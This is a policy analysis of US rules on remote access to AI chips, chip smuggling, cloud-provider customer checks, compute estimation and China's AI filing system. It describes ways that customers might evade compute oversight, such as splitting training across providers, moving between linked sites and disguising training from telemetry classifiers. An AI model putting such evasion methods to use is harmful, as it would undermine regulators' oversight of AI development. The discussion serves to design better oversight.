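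The control restricts the chips and makes the rental a reason to withhold them, but it still does not make renting an export. Wiley concludes from this that the bureau has narrowed its 2009 position without abandoning it. A Chinese company that rents a chip in a Virginia data centre appears to fall outside the section, because the chip has never left the United States. The bureau describes the new restrictions as applying to overseas data centres.

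Suppose an operator in Malaysia owns 5,000 H100s. A company with a parent in Shanghai rents 500 of them, and one with a parent in Shenzhen rents 400. Each H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the 900 chips total about 14.2 million. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) applies the threshold to the total that a data centre provides to such companies. On that reading, the operator exceeds the threshold, although neither tenant does alone. The bureau's summary leaves some doubt because it refers to computing power for "an entity", in the singular.

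*Linked data centres*, which share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole, have their totals counted together, so the operator cannot solve the problem by moving a tenant from one linked site to another. Separate sites each get their own allowance. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese-owned customers from the rest. That may be good legal advice, but it also suggests how a tenant could rent 700 chips at each of five unconnected sites.

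The duty continues after delivery. If the Malaysian operator bought its chips for local customers and later signs up the two Chinese-owned companies, it needs a licence for the change, even if it took no part in the original export. The operator therefore has to enforce the controls too. The common exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American parts does not apply, so nobody can avoid the section by building the chips into a foreign server.

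Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that do not "face future export restrictions". This threat gives operators that want to buy more American chips a reason to comply, but it is weaker against those that have all the chips they need or can buy Chinese ones.

The bureau exempts commercial *recommender systems*, which choose the products or videos that a shop or social network shows each user. It says they do not pose the same threat to national security. Without this exception, the rule would have affected Chinese-owned shopping and video services that rent chips around the world.

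The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where Commerce sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), chips for American-owned companies are exempt if monthly reports are filed. Commerce may also punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them.

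The rule is an *interim final rule*, meaning it took effect before the public could comment. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027, and the bureau can still change the threshold or the method for adding sites together.

### The threshold in chips

Dividing 12,000,000 by a chip's TPP gives the number of chips at the threshold. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 times 16, or about 15,800. Nvidia's newer B200 performs about 4,500 trillion a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 36,000.

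| Chip | TPP | Chips at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| AMD MI325X | just under 21,000 | about 570 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 330 |

The line therefore stays in the same place as chips improve, but fewer of them fit under it.

The limit of 12,000,000 TPP restricts how fast a customer can compute, but not for how long. At 16-bit precision, it equals 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than four years at that rate, even if every chip worked at its peak. Real training runs often achieve well under half of the peak, so nobody would train a leading model this way. But a run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, would take 154 days at peak, or a little over a year at 40% of peak.

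The threshold leaves ample room for running trained models. A customer just below it could run about 75 copies of the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example at once, using ten H100s for each, or about 250 compressed copies, using three for each. The bureau says it wants to prevent both the training and the running of advanced models, but the threshold hinders training much more than running.

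### Smuggling and hidden owners

Section 744.24 took effect too recently for anyone to measure compliance. There is more evidence on the older rules, and much of it is discouraging. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. That figure shows how much of their intended effect the controls had lost, but it doesn't measure lawbreaking, because although smuggling was always illegal, most of the renting was lawful until November.

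Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, is the best-known case. According to Grunewald, it reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. If all 136,000 had been H100s rented to such customers, they would have come to nearly 180 times the new threshold.

US officials also suspect that some of the chips went to China. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips. Nvidia said it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them told reporters or officials that they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all of the missing chips in other warehouses, though it has not published a count. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation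 into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation and that US authorities say Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

A seller had reason to question Megaspeed early, whatever happened to the missing 50,000. Alibaba reportedly lent the company money and took its Malaysian business as security. Reporters who visited its Singapore office in 2025 found two employees and learned that most of the directors were in China. Under the headquarters test, a subsidiary with a Chinese parent counts as Chinese, but a company with Chinese lenders, directors and customers may not. The new rule requires exporters and data centres to look into direct and indirect ownership and control. This could expose some of these arrangements, but it will not help much if a company's documents do not name the person who controls it.

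Other cases involve buyers that look implausible. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. A Bangkok firm, OBON, reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers in that case. Grunewald calculates that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when Thailand has only a few hundred. According to Chinese financing documents, the AI developer Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor shop. Moonshot disputes the documents.

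An order for thousands of AI servers from a liquor shop's subsidiary is close to a textbook warning sign. Sellers missed such signs or had too little reason to act on them. Megaspeed's chips averaged about $34,000 each, so the fixed civil penalty of $374,474 equals the price of about eleven chips. A dealer handling thousands of chips could treat that as a business expense. Prison and the larger fines based on a deal's value are more likely to deter it, but only if investigators find the chips.

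Blacklists of names have a similar weakness. Universities on a US blacklist obtained Nvidia chips, according to *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026). An honest seller can check a name in seconds, but a blacklisted university can buy through a company that is not on the list.

The evidence shows that a large, organised buyer can often get past a seller that checks only its immediate customer, but it doesn't prove that the controls failed. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China since Washington allowed licensed sales in December 2025. Smuggled chips are slower and more expensive to obtain, and come without the manufacturer's normal support. Chinese developers would presumably own far more Nvidia hardware if anyone could sell it to them.

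### Objections to the new rule

Morrison Foerster encourages companies to send the bureau comments on the threshold and the method for adding linked sites together. Both affect ordinary operators, which may balance work across data centres in several countries for good technical reasons and now have to know the ultimate owner of every large customer at all of them. The law firm also objects that the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier projects in which Chinese companies had remote access. Operators that relied on the opinions of 2009 and 2014 may worry that officials will now treat old contracts as violations.

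In May 2025 the bureau had warned providers that they might need a licence if they knew a customer would use rented chips to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. That warning covered a narrow set of military uses, so a provider serving an online shop had little reason to think it applied.

Another complaint is about who wrote the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". This matters because the bureau's staff will have to interpret the text, answer companies' questions and decide the licences, and they received no public comments before the rule took effect.

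Heim and Egan's 2023 warning applies with some force to the result. A Chinese developer that can no longer rent in Malaysia may rent from an operator with Chinese chips, or pay a smuggler. Smuggling moves the hardware from a data centre where someone could have switched it off to a place where nobody in Washington can. But the developer could already use smuggled chips in addition to rented ones, and the new rule makes it harder to get as much computing power overall. Much depends on whether the bureau grants licences to operators that monitor their tenants well. If it does, case-by-case review could come close to the supervised renting that Heim and Egan preferred.

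### Who rents and what they run

Section 744.24 restricts access based on who owns the customer. Suppose a Chinese-owned laboratory and an American-owned one each rent 2,000 H100s from the same Malaysian operator and train identical models without any safety tests. The operator needs a licence to serve the first laboratory but can serve the second without telling anyone what that laboratory is training. This distinction makes sense for a rule against a foreign rival, but a government that wanted to stop dangerous or unregistered models would have to treat the two laboratories alike.

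The exception for recommender systems is the main part of the rule that depends on what the chips are used for, and it will be difficult to police because a cluster that ranks videos during the day can train a language model at night. The operator knows how many chips the tenant is using, but without the workload checks that researchers have proposed, it may have to trust what the tenant says about their use.

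The conditions on model weights in the January licence policy raise the same difficulty. A data centre can promise to keep the weights where they are, but an 800-gigabyte model takes about eleven minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, and the copy looks like any other large file unless someone inspects it. When the United States repealed the Diffusion Rule, it also gave up the separate export category for model weights that the rule had created.

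A registry could still borrow from export law. Under the knowledge standard, a cloud provider could not ignore clear signs that a large customer was running an unregistered model, but it would not have to inspect every customer's files. The duty to seek permission after a change of use would also suit AI systems, which often change after their first approval. Controls on chip exports also give a government some leverage over foreign data centres that its courts could not easily reach.

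That control is weaker over smaller systems. The study assistant needs only about 1/250 of the computing power at which section 744.24 begins to apply.

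## What cloud providers can check and stop

To comply with section 744.24 of the export rules, a data centre has to know who owns its customers. To enforce an AI registry, it would also need to know what those customers run. Most ideas for doing this go back to two papers. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, adapted the identity checks that banks carry out. They are the same two researchers who advised the US government against a blanket ban on renting chips to Chinese companies. A year later, Heim and colleagues described four roles for a cloud provider:

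- A *securer* protects models and data from theft.
- A *record keeper* stores data on who used how much computing power.
- A *verifier* checks customers' identities and some of what they say about their work.
- An *enforcer* limits or ends service to those who break the rules.

Security matters to a registry because a thief who copies a registered model's weights can run the model elsewhere, unsupervised. Heim and colleagues judge that a careful provider and customer can keep out most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not state-backed hackers.

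Suppose a laboratory wants to rent 40,000 H100s. Put together, the proposals would have the provider do the following:

1. Carry out a know-your-customer check on the laboratory.
2. Measure how much computing power it uses.
3. Work out whether it is training a model or running one.
4. Compare the job with the laboratory's entry in the registry.
5. Report any mismatch to the authority.
6. Slow or suspend the job if the rules require it.

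Providers already measure usage, because they charge for it. Comparing a job with the registry is much harder, because a provider normally can't see which model a customer is running.

### Verifying the customer

Egan and Heim propose that the provider collect the laboratory's proof of incorporation, registered address and tax number, and the names of its directors and senior managers. The provider would also identify every *beneficial owner*, meaning anyone who controls the laboratory or owns at least 25% of it, and record that person's nationality, home address and identity number. It would check these details against government registers and ask for an outline of the project. If the laboratory planned to sublet some of the chips, the provider would look into the subtenants too.

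Some customers would warrant a report to the government even if their paperwork were in order. Egan and Heim's warning signs include unclear funding, large flows of data to a country of concern, and a request for far more computing power than today's leading models needed. Asking about funding might have helped with Megaspeed, the Singapore company that reportedly borrowed from Alibaba, because a list of shareholders does not include lenders.

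These checks would take a lot of work per customer, but few customers would need them. An order for thousands of chips costs tens of millions of dollars and usually goes through a sales team, which already wants to be sure the customer can pay. Egan and Heim expect most customers to use either far less computing power than the threshold or far more, so few would need watching as they approached it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates such checks as "near-term", meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research. The main difficulty he sees is that a customer refused by one provider can go to another.

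### What the provider already knows

A customer can describe its project however it likes, so the provider needs something to compare the description with. Heim and colleagues surveyed the data that providers collect:

| Data | Examples | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment card, internet address | Yes, much of it |
| Billing data | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Hardly at all |
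| Cluster data | Power use, traffic between machines | Partly, by changing the job and probably slowing it down |
| Chip data | How busy the processors and memory are | Partly, at a similar cost |
| The customer's own files | Program code, training data, settings | Providers normally do not collect these |

A cloud provider can learn a good deal about what an AI laboratory is doing from its chip use and network traffic, without opening any files. If the laboratory's chips work at a steady rate for weeks, exchange large amounts of data with each other and send little to the internet, the laboratory is probably training a large model. If the traffic goes mainly to and from the internet and is heaviest when people are awake, the laboratory is more likely to be serving users.

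Billing records can be used today, according to Ansari's April study. But each provider's records cover only its own customers, and none cover the computing that companies do on their own hardware.

### Calculating training compute

The provider can estimate the size of a training run from four numbers:

**training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds**

*Utilisation* is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. The bill lists the number of chips and the hours, and the manufacturer publishes the peak speed, but the provider has to measure utilisation or assume a value.

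Take 760 H100s, roughly the number at which section 744.24 begins to apply. Each performs up to 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 90 days contain 7,776,000 seconds. At 40% utilisation, the result is:

760 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take over ten years. A developer would need about 32,500 H100s to finish it in 90 days. The laboratory with 40,000 would finish in 73 days.

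Egan and Heim propose warning the provider when a customer has used 50% and 80% of the threshold. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, the warnings would come after about 37 and 59 days. After the second warning, the provider would have two more weeks to complete its checks and ask for a registration number. If the laboratory reached the threshold without passing the checks, the provider would end the laboratory's access.

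The estimate can be wrong in several ways. A provider that doesn't measure utilisation can calculate an upper limit by assuming that every chip always works at its peak, but the laboratory would then appear to cross the threshold after 29 days instead of 73. The laboratory may also have used much of its compute for experiments. Egan and Heim estimate that a developer may use two to four times as much compute in total as the training itself needs, so a customer that has used 10^26 FLOP may have trained a model with only a quarter of that. Heim and colleagues would let customers show that they had trained several small models instead of one large one.

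Even a chip's peak speed can be disputed. Heim and colleagues calculated in 2024 that a run of 10^26 FLOP would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. With the peak speed used here, the formula gives about 38,000. A rule would have to specify the peak speed of each chip, or two providers could report very different figures for the same job.

Even a rough estimate would improve on what regulators have. According to Ansari's April study, neither the European Union nor the United Kingdom has an independent technical way to check developers' figures, and the United States had none under its revoked executive order.

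### Telling training from inference

The formula gives the number of operations but not their purpose. A provider can distinguish training from inference because the two use chips differently. In inference, data passes forward through the model to produce an answer. Training also works backwards through the model to calculate how each weight contributed to the error, then adjusts the weights. The backward calculation takes about twice as many operations as the forward one. When thousands of chips train a model together, they also have to stop and exchange results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls regularly.

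Early classifiers reached 95% accuracy on more than 3,000 jobs from a supercomputer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Heim and colleagues doubted that classifiers would do as well on a commercial cloud, because researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. They also thought a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

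Nobody in those tests was trying to hide anything. Three studies from 2026 examined what happens when somebody does.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier to detect training runs from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time, missing about 1% of the training runs and wrongly flagging about 3% of the other jobs. Over five rounds, they then devised ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to detect them. Its accuracy averaged 92.2% on types of disguise it had not been trained on, but ranged from 43% to 87% in the hardest cases.

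A cloud provider can rely on such readings more than a regulator can, because a customer who rents a chip doesn't control the system that reports them. The data centre's owner does, and could send a regulator forged or old readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping their own probe around a chip's power cable. From five seconds of recording, they could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. An improved detector caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time, until they added a rule that raised the figure to at least 98%. All the measurements come from a single H200, so other chips may give different results.

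Using one power meter for a whole data centre would be simpler than putting a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that such a meter picks up the rhythm of training. When nobody tries to hide the training, the method detects at least 96% of runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Acting on every five-minute reading would still produce about three false alarms a day. With a full day of readings, the method catches at least 87% of runs that use the best disguise, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale tests, that disguise required 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model.

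These numbers are promising, but Kimpson and colleagues simulated the power data instead of measuring it in a real data centre. Other equipment with a similar rhythm would also cause false alarms. Modern training may also be harder to recognise. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces many answers and learns from the best ones, so much of the computing is inference even though the job is training. Gargiulo and Kulp found that training is recognisable mainly by the moment when the weights change, and that moment may be a small part of a reinforcement learning job.

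A provider can use the classifiers to choose which customers to question, but they aren't accurate enough to justify cutting anyone off automatically. With a false-alarm rate of 3%, a provider that checked 100,000 small inference jobs would wrongly flag 3,000 of them. If it checked only its 200 largest jobs, it would wrongly flag six, few enough for an employee to phone the customers in an afternoon. Heim and colleagues recommend this kind of filter. A provider would identify the hardware that can efficiently train an advanced model, ask the customers who use it to declare what they are doing, compare their declarations with the classifier's results, and follow up the doubtful cases.

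### Where the threshold should be

A size filter works only if dangerous models take a lot of computing power to train. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used under 10^26 FLOP (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. The figure covers reinforcement learning as well as initial training, according to a clarification relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN 2026), so counting more stages of training would not bring these models above 10^26 FLOP.

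A cloud provider that looked only for training runs of at least 10^26 FLOP would have missed most of Anthropic's models for the year, though its very strongest may have exceeded that amount. A registry that captured only a few of a leading company's models would have a serious gap.

Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers since June, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He added that the break-in at Hugging Face fell outside the rules because they relied on 10^26 alone. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. Companies seldom ask for rules that mainly burden themselves, so this makes the recommendation more credible.

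At 10^25 FLOP, a provider would have to watch customers who use about 3,250 H100s for 90 days. That is a tenth of the previous number but still more than four times the amount at which section 744.24 begins to apply. The lower threshold would also cover more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI warns that regulators with a fixed compute threshold will have to either handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Better algorithms, however, are a reason to lower it. No fixed threshold can address both concerns for long, which is why Egan and Heim wanted the government to review it regularly.

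Lowering the threshold would not help with research that makes training cheaper. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of those methods with fewer than eight H100s or the equivalent. No cloud provider could treat every customer that rents so few chips as a potential frontier laboratory.

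Kaplan discusses a different measure, *pretraining loss*, which describes how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. It reflects what a model can do more closely than the number of operations does. But the developer calculates it from the model and its data, so a cloud provider couldn't work it out from a bill or a power meter. Developers could use it to limit themselves, but a provider would have to trust the result they reported.

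### Why inference is harder to supervise

Training runs end, and few are very large, but inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model. Ansari notes in a September study of inference that identity checks for training involve a few large customers with long jobs, whereas inference arrives as a very large number of small requests, many of them written by other programs. If the study company rents chips for its maths assistant, the provider knows the company but none of the students.

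The amount of compute is also less informative for inference than for training. Training compute gives some idea of how capable the model will be, while inference compute mostly reflects how many people are using the model and how fast it answers. A popular recipe assistant may need thousands of chips, while a criminal group may need only ten to run a large model that helps it break into computers. Ten H100s at 40% utilisation perform about 1.2 × 10^23 operations in a year, or roughly 0.1% of 10^26 operations.

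To enforce a registry of models, a cloud provider therefore has to know which model a customer is running instead of how large it is. A classifier can detect that a customer is running a model, but it can't identify which one.

### What remote attestation could add

Remote attestation could give the provider the missing name. Nvidia's H100 and many recent processors from Intel and AMD have a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area in which a program can run without the machine's owner being able to read or change it. The check would work roughly like this:

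1. The provider sends the protected area a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
2. The hardware computes hashes of the program and the model weights it has loaded.
3. It signs the hashes and the random number with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
4. The provider verifies the signature and looks for the hashes in the registry.

The provider would learn that the customer is running a registered model, but would not see the model's weights or its users' questions. Heim and colleagues cautioned in 2024 that nobody had fully validated such methods in practice.

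A genuine report covers only the machine that produced it. The customer could attest a registered model on one group of chips and run an unregistered one on another, so the provider would have to require reports from every machine large enough to matter.

The provider also has to trust the chip. A domestic regulator might accept the manufacturer's assurance, but a foreign government might suspect a hidden flaw. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a method that does not require this trust. Devices on the data centre's outside connections would hash everything that enters or leaves. The operator would keep the data, and an auditor would receive only the hashes. The auditor would later pick some hashes at random, and the operator would have to supply the matching data to a secure facility that could repeat the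 computation.

The auditor would need to check only a small sample of records. If an operator misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing it. But the operator would have to store all its traffic for as long as the rules required. It could also still run an undeclared job, though it would be hard to get the results out of the building unnoticed. Cankaya and colleagues describe a design and estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

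Scher's list of possible checks includes a stricter option, chips that run only approved models. Such a chip would block an unregistered model without any action by the cloud provider. This would require a hardware change that the millions of chips already in use would not have.

### Reporting and suspending

Heim and colleagues note that a provider could base a suspension either on its own checks or on information from the police.

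Providers routinely close the accounts of customers who break their terms, but without attestation they can't single out one model. If a customer runs ten products and one is unregistered, the provider may have to choose between suspending all ten and asking the customer to switch off the unregistered one. It could also slow a job down or give it fewer chips while it waits for an answer, much as a bank delays a suspicious payment.

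Suspending a customer by mistake does much less harm during training than during inference. Developers save copies of a model during training, so a laboratory that is wrongly suspended can resume from the last copy. It loses time, which may be expensive on 40,000 chips, but its customers notice nothing. If a provider wrongly suspends the study assistant on the evening before an exam, every student loses it at once. It would therefore make sense to let providers pause a large unregistered training run quickly, but to require an official decision before they take down a running product.

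Those saved copies also limit what a suspension can achieve, because a laboratory that has downloaded one can continue training with another provider. A suspension on day 59 is far more effective than one on day 73, which is the practical argument for early warnings.

### What banks' experience suggests

US banks have to identify their customers, look more closely at risky ones, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide on fighting financial crime in 2022. FinCEN, which supervises the system and reads the reports, received $229 million in the 2024 federal budget, with funding for 350 staff. The estimate for US spending by financial institutions is nearly 180 times that budget.

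Customer checks for large training runs would cost far less than the checks banks do, because a cloud provider would check only its largest customers, while banks have to check ordinary account holders. If the government extended the checks to everyone who rents a few chips for inference, the costs would begin to resemble those of banking.

The number of reports banks filed has depended on enforcement. From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the reporting rules and few banks obeyed them. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reports rose sharply and customers became more evasive. Cloud providers would presumably respond as banks did, so a reporting duty without inspections or fines would produce little information.

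The rise in reports after 1985 is evidence that banks feared penalties, but it doesn't show how much money laundering they prevented. Decades later, criminals were still using shell companies to hide from FinCEN, which led the agency to require companies to name the people who control them. A registry might have an advantage because a provider can measure 10^26 FLOP, whereas a bank often has to guess whether a payment is suspicious. That advantage would shrink if regulators asked providers to report "suspicious" AI use without defining it.

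Banks also get international help that cloud providers lack, and nothing comparable exists for rented computing power. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets common standards and lists countries that fail to meet them. The Egmont Group connects 166 national financial intelligence units, so investigators in one country can learn about a transfer that a bank reported in another.

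### Jobs divided among providers

A developer could avoid triggering a warning about its use of computing power by dividing the work among several cloud providers. Suppose it rents 8,000 H100s from each of five providers for 90 days. At 40% utilisation, each provider would record about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the amount that triggers the first warning under a 10^26 threshold. Together the chips would perform about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. US bank customers used a similar tactic, called *structuring*, to avoid the reports that banks have to file on cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and Congress made it a crime.

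Training one model in five places at once is difficult because the chips have to exchange data constantly, so developers prefer a single cluster with fast connections. Moving from one provider to the next is easier. The laboratory could train on 40,000 chips for 30 days, copy the unfinished model and continue elsewhere. The first provider would record only 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to look at the speed of computation as well as the total. If a customer could reach the threshold within 73 days, the provider should ask questions on the first day, even if the customer says it will leave after a month.

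Speed doesn't help providers find the five smaller clusters. They would have to pool their records or send them to an authority that adds them up. The pooled records would need to include beneficial owners, since a developer could use a different company for each contract. They would also need to show what kind of job each customer ran, or five unrelated online shops with the same investor could look like one secret training run. Rahman and Tajdari point out that finding divided jobs depends on every provider being able to classify the work on its own chips.

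Because cloud providers compete with each other, competition law may restrict what they can share about their customers. Egan and Heim suggest that Congress or the competition authorities could protect a carefully designed information exchange. As a precedent, they cite a US policy statement that sharing information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Providers could also use *private set intersection*, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the others. The method finds only exact matches, so it could miss an owner whose name two providers spell differently. It also can't find customers of a provider that hasn't joined, which gives developers with something to hide a strong reason to choose such a provider.

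## App stores that check AI services before listing them

A cloud provider would need new technology to learn which model a customer is running. Chinese app stores ask developers which model their app uses, and can check the answer against an official list. Since August 2023, China has required companies to register most *generative AI* services, which produce text, images, sound or video, on this list before offering them to the public.

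### Filing and registration

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, publishes the list. Its rules cover services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and officials interpret this broadly enough to include almost any public chatbot or image generator. Research models that the public cannot use do not need an entry, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*.

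A company whose service has its own model applies to the national regulator for a *filing*, but one whose app directly calls a model that someone else has filed needs only a *registration* with a local office. Such apps usually call the model through an *API*, an interface that lets one program use another. If the study company sent its students' maths problems to a filed model, it would need a registration. If it fine-tuned its own copy of the model, it would probably have to file that copy, because it would no longer be calling the filed model directly. China thus puts the duty on whoever offers the service to the public, which avoids some of the uncertainty in New York's law about modified models.

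In both cases the company must display the model's name and its official number prominently in the app or on the product page.

China's list of filed generative AI services had 346 entries at the end of March 2025, the news site TechNode reported. By 31 October 2026 it had 1,245, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The figures in between come from MLex (2025), MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

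| Date | Filed services | Registered applications |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | 346 | 159 |
| 30 June 2025 | 439 | 233 |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Registrations have recently overtaken filings. In January and February 2026, 48 services completed a filing and 46 completed a registration, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). New filings in September and October numbered 133, and new registrations numbered 224. More companies are apparently building on a filed model than submitting their own.

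Qian examined more than 6,000 filing records from the end of 2025 or earlier in *China's AI Landscape*, but they come from several datasets and are not comparable with the 1,245.

### How a service gets its number

The procedure has never been fully written down in public. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, reconstructed it in 2024 from official documents and interviews with lawyers who had guided companies through it. (Bit Wise is the pseudonym of a contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk.) The lawyers contradicted each other on some details, but the main steps were these:

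1. The company makes an *algorithm filing*, an older procedure from 2022 that is largely a formality.
2. If the product is open to the public, the company also files the model. It submits a report on its own security assessment, its service agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It gives officials test accounts so that they can question the model before launch.
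4. If the answers do not satisfy them, the company adjusts the model and they test it again.

Officials test the model from the outside. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) studied the manual for the older algorithm filing and found that companies had to list their datasets, but that the government did not appear to gain direct access to their code.

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang describes a light procedure in which many companies merely register their assessments. Matt Sheehan argues that officials turned it into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. The test accounts and repeated rounds that Bit Wise describes support Sheehan's view. A company can't formally fail, but it may have to keep trying for a long time, and the regulator publishes only the successes. In May 2024 the news outlet 36Kr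 counted 305 Chinese models and found that about 45% had completed a filing. Officials had not necessarily held up the rest, since 60 of the 305 came from research institutions that may never have applied.

Everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that the tests were mainly about content. The rules require chatbots to reflect "core socialist values", and a keyword list is a reasonable way to check for that, but it would reveal little about whether a model can help someone break into a computer network. China has shown that a government can make hundreds of developers submit their models for testing before launch. China's experience is much weaker evidence that such tests would find dangerous capabilities.

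Oxford China Policy Lab's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026) notes that provincial offices differ in how rigorously they assess services. In 2024 one lawyer told Bit Wise that the regulator was struggling to keep up with applications and might reserve the full procedure for high-risk models. The list was then less than a sixth as long as it is now. Registration presumably reduces this workload somewhat, because officials do not have to retest the same underlying model for every app that uses it.

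Services that depend on foreign software or servers get a more cautious review. *Cybersecurity 2026*, by the lawyers Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), explains that officials see such software and servers as a weak point because they are outside Chinese jurisdiction and often lack controls on sensitive content. Apple, which runs one of the stores that have to enforce these rules, also had to wait for approval of its own AI features. Apple Intelligence won Chinese approval in July 2026, more than a year and a half after its American launch. *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (Tate, 2026) reported that Apple would work with the Chinese companies Baidu and Alibaba. In November Apple completed a further filing to add tablets and laptops, according to a headline carried by Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), so a filing can evidently be tied to particular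 kinds of device.

### What the stores have to check

The stores' main duty predates the list. It comes from Article 13 of China's rules on *deep synthesis* (an official term that covers most generative AI), which took effect in January 2023. The article requires app stores to verify that the provider of such an app has completed its security assessment and filing. If an app breaks the rules, the store has to refuse to list it, issue a warning, suspend it or remove it.

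A separate rule from 2023 covers apps whether or not they use AI. Developers must file their apps with the telecommunications authorities, and stores may not distribute unfiled apps. Norton Rose Fulbright (2023) point out that the duty extends to *mini-apps*, which open inside another app without a download. A developer therefore can't avoid it by moving a chatbot from the app store into a messaging service. The stores must also file details about themselves. Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Enforces New Filing Rules on Smartphone App Stores* reported in 2023 that the first 26 to do so included stores run by Tencent, Huawei, Xiaomi and Samsung, but not Apple's.

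A store can apply these checks only if it knows that an app contains AI. Under Article 7 of the labelling rules, which have applied since September 2025, the store must ask the developer during review whether the app provides generative AI services. If it does, the store must check the developer's materials on labelling, according to the English text in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). The labels are a notice that users can see and a record hidden in the file's data. A developer could still submit its study assistant as a calculator, but it would now have to lie to the store. The store could then remove the app for the false answer without assessing the model.

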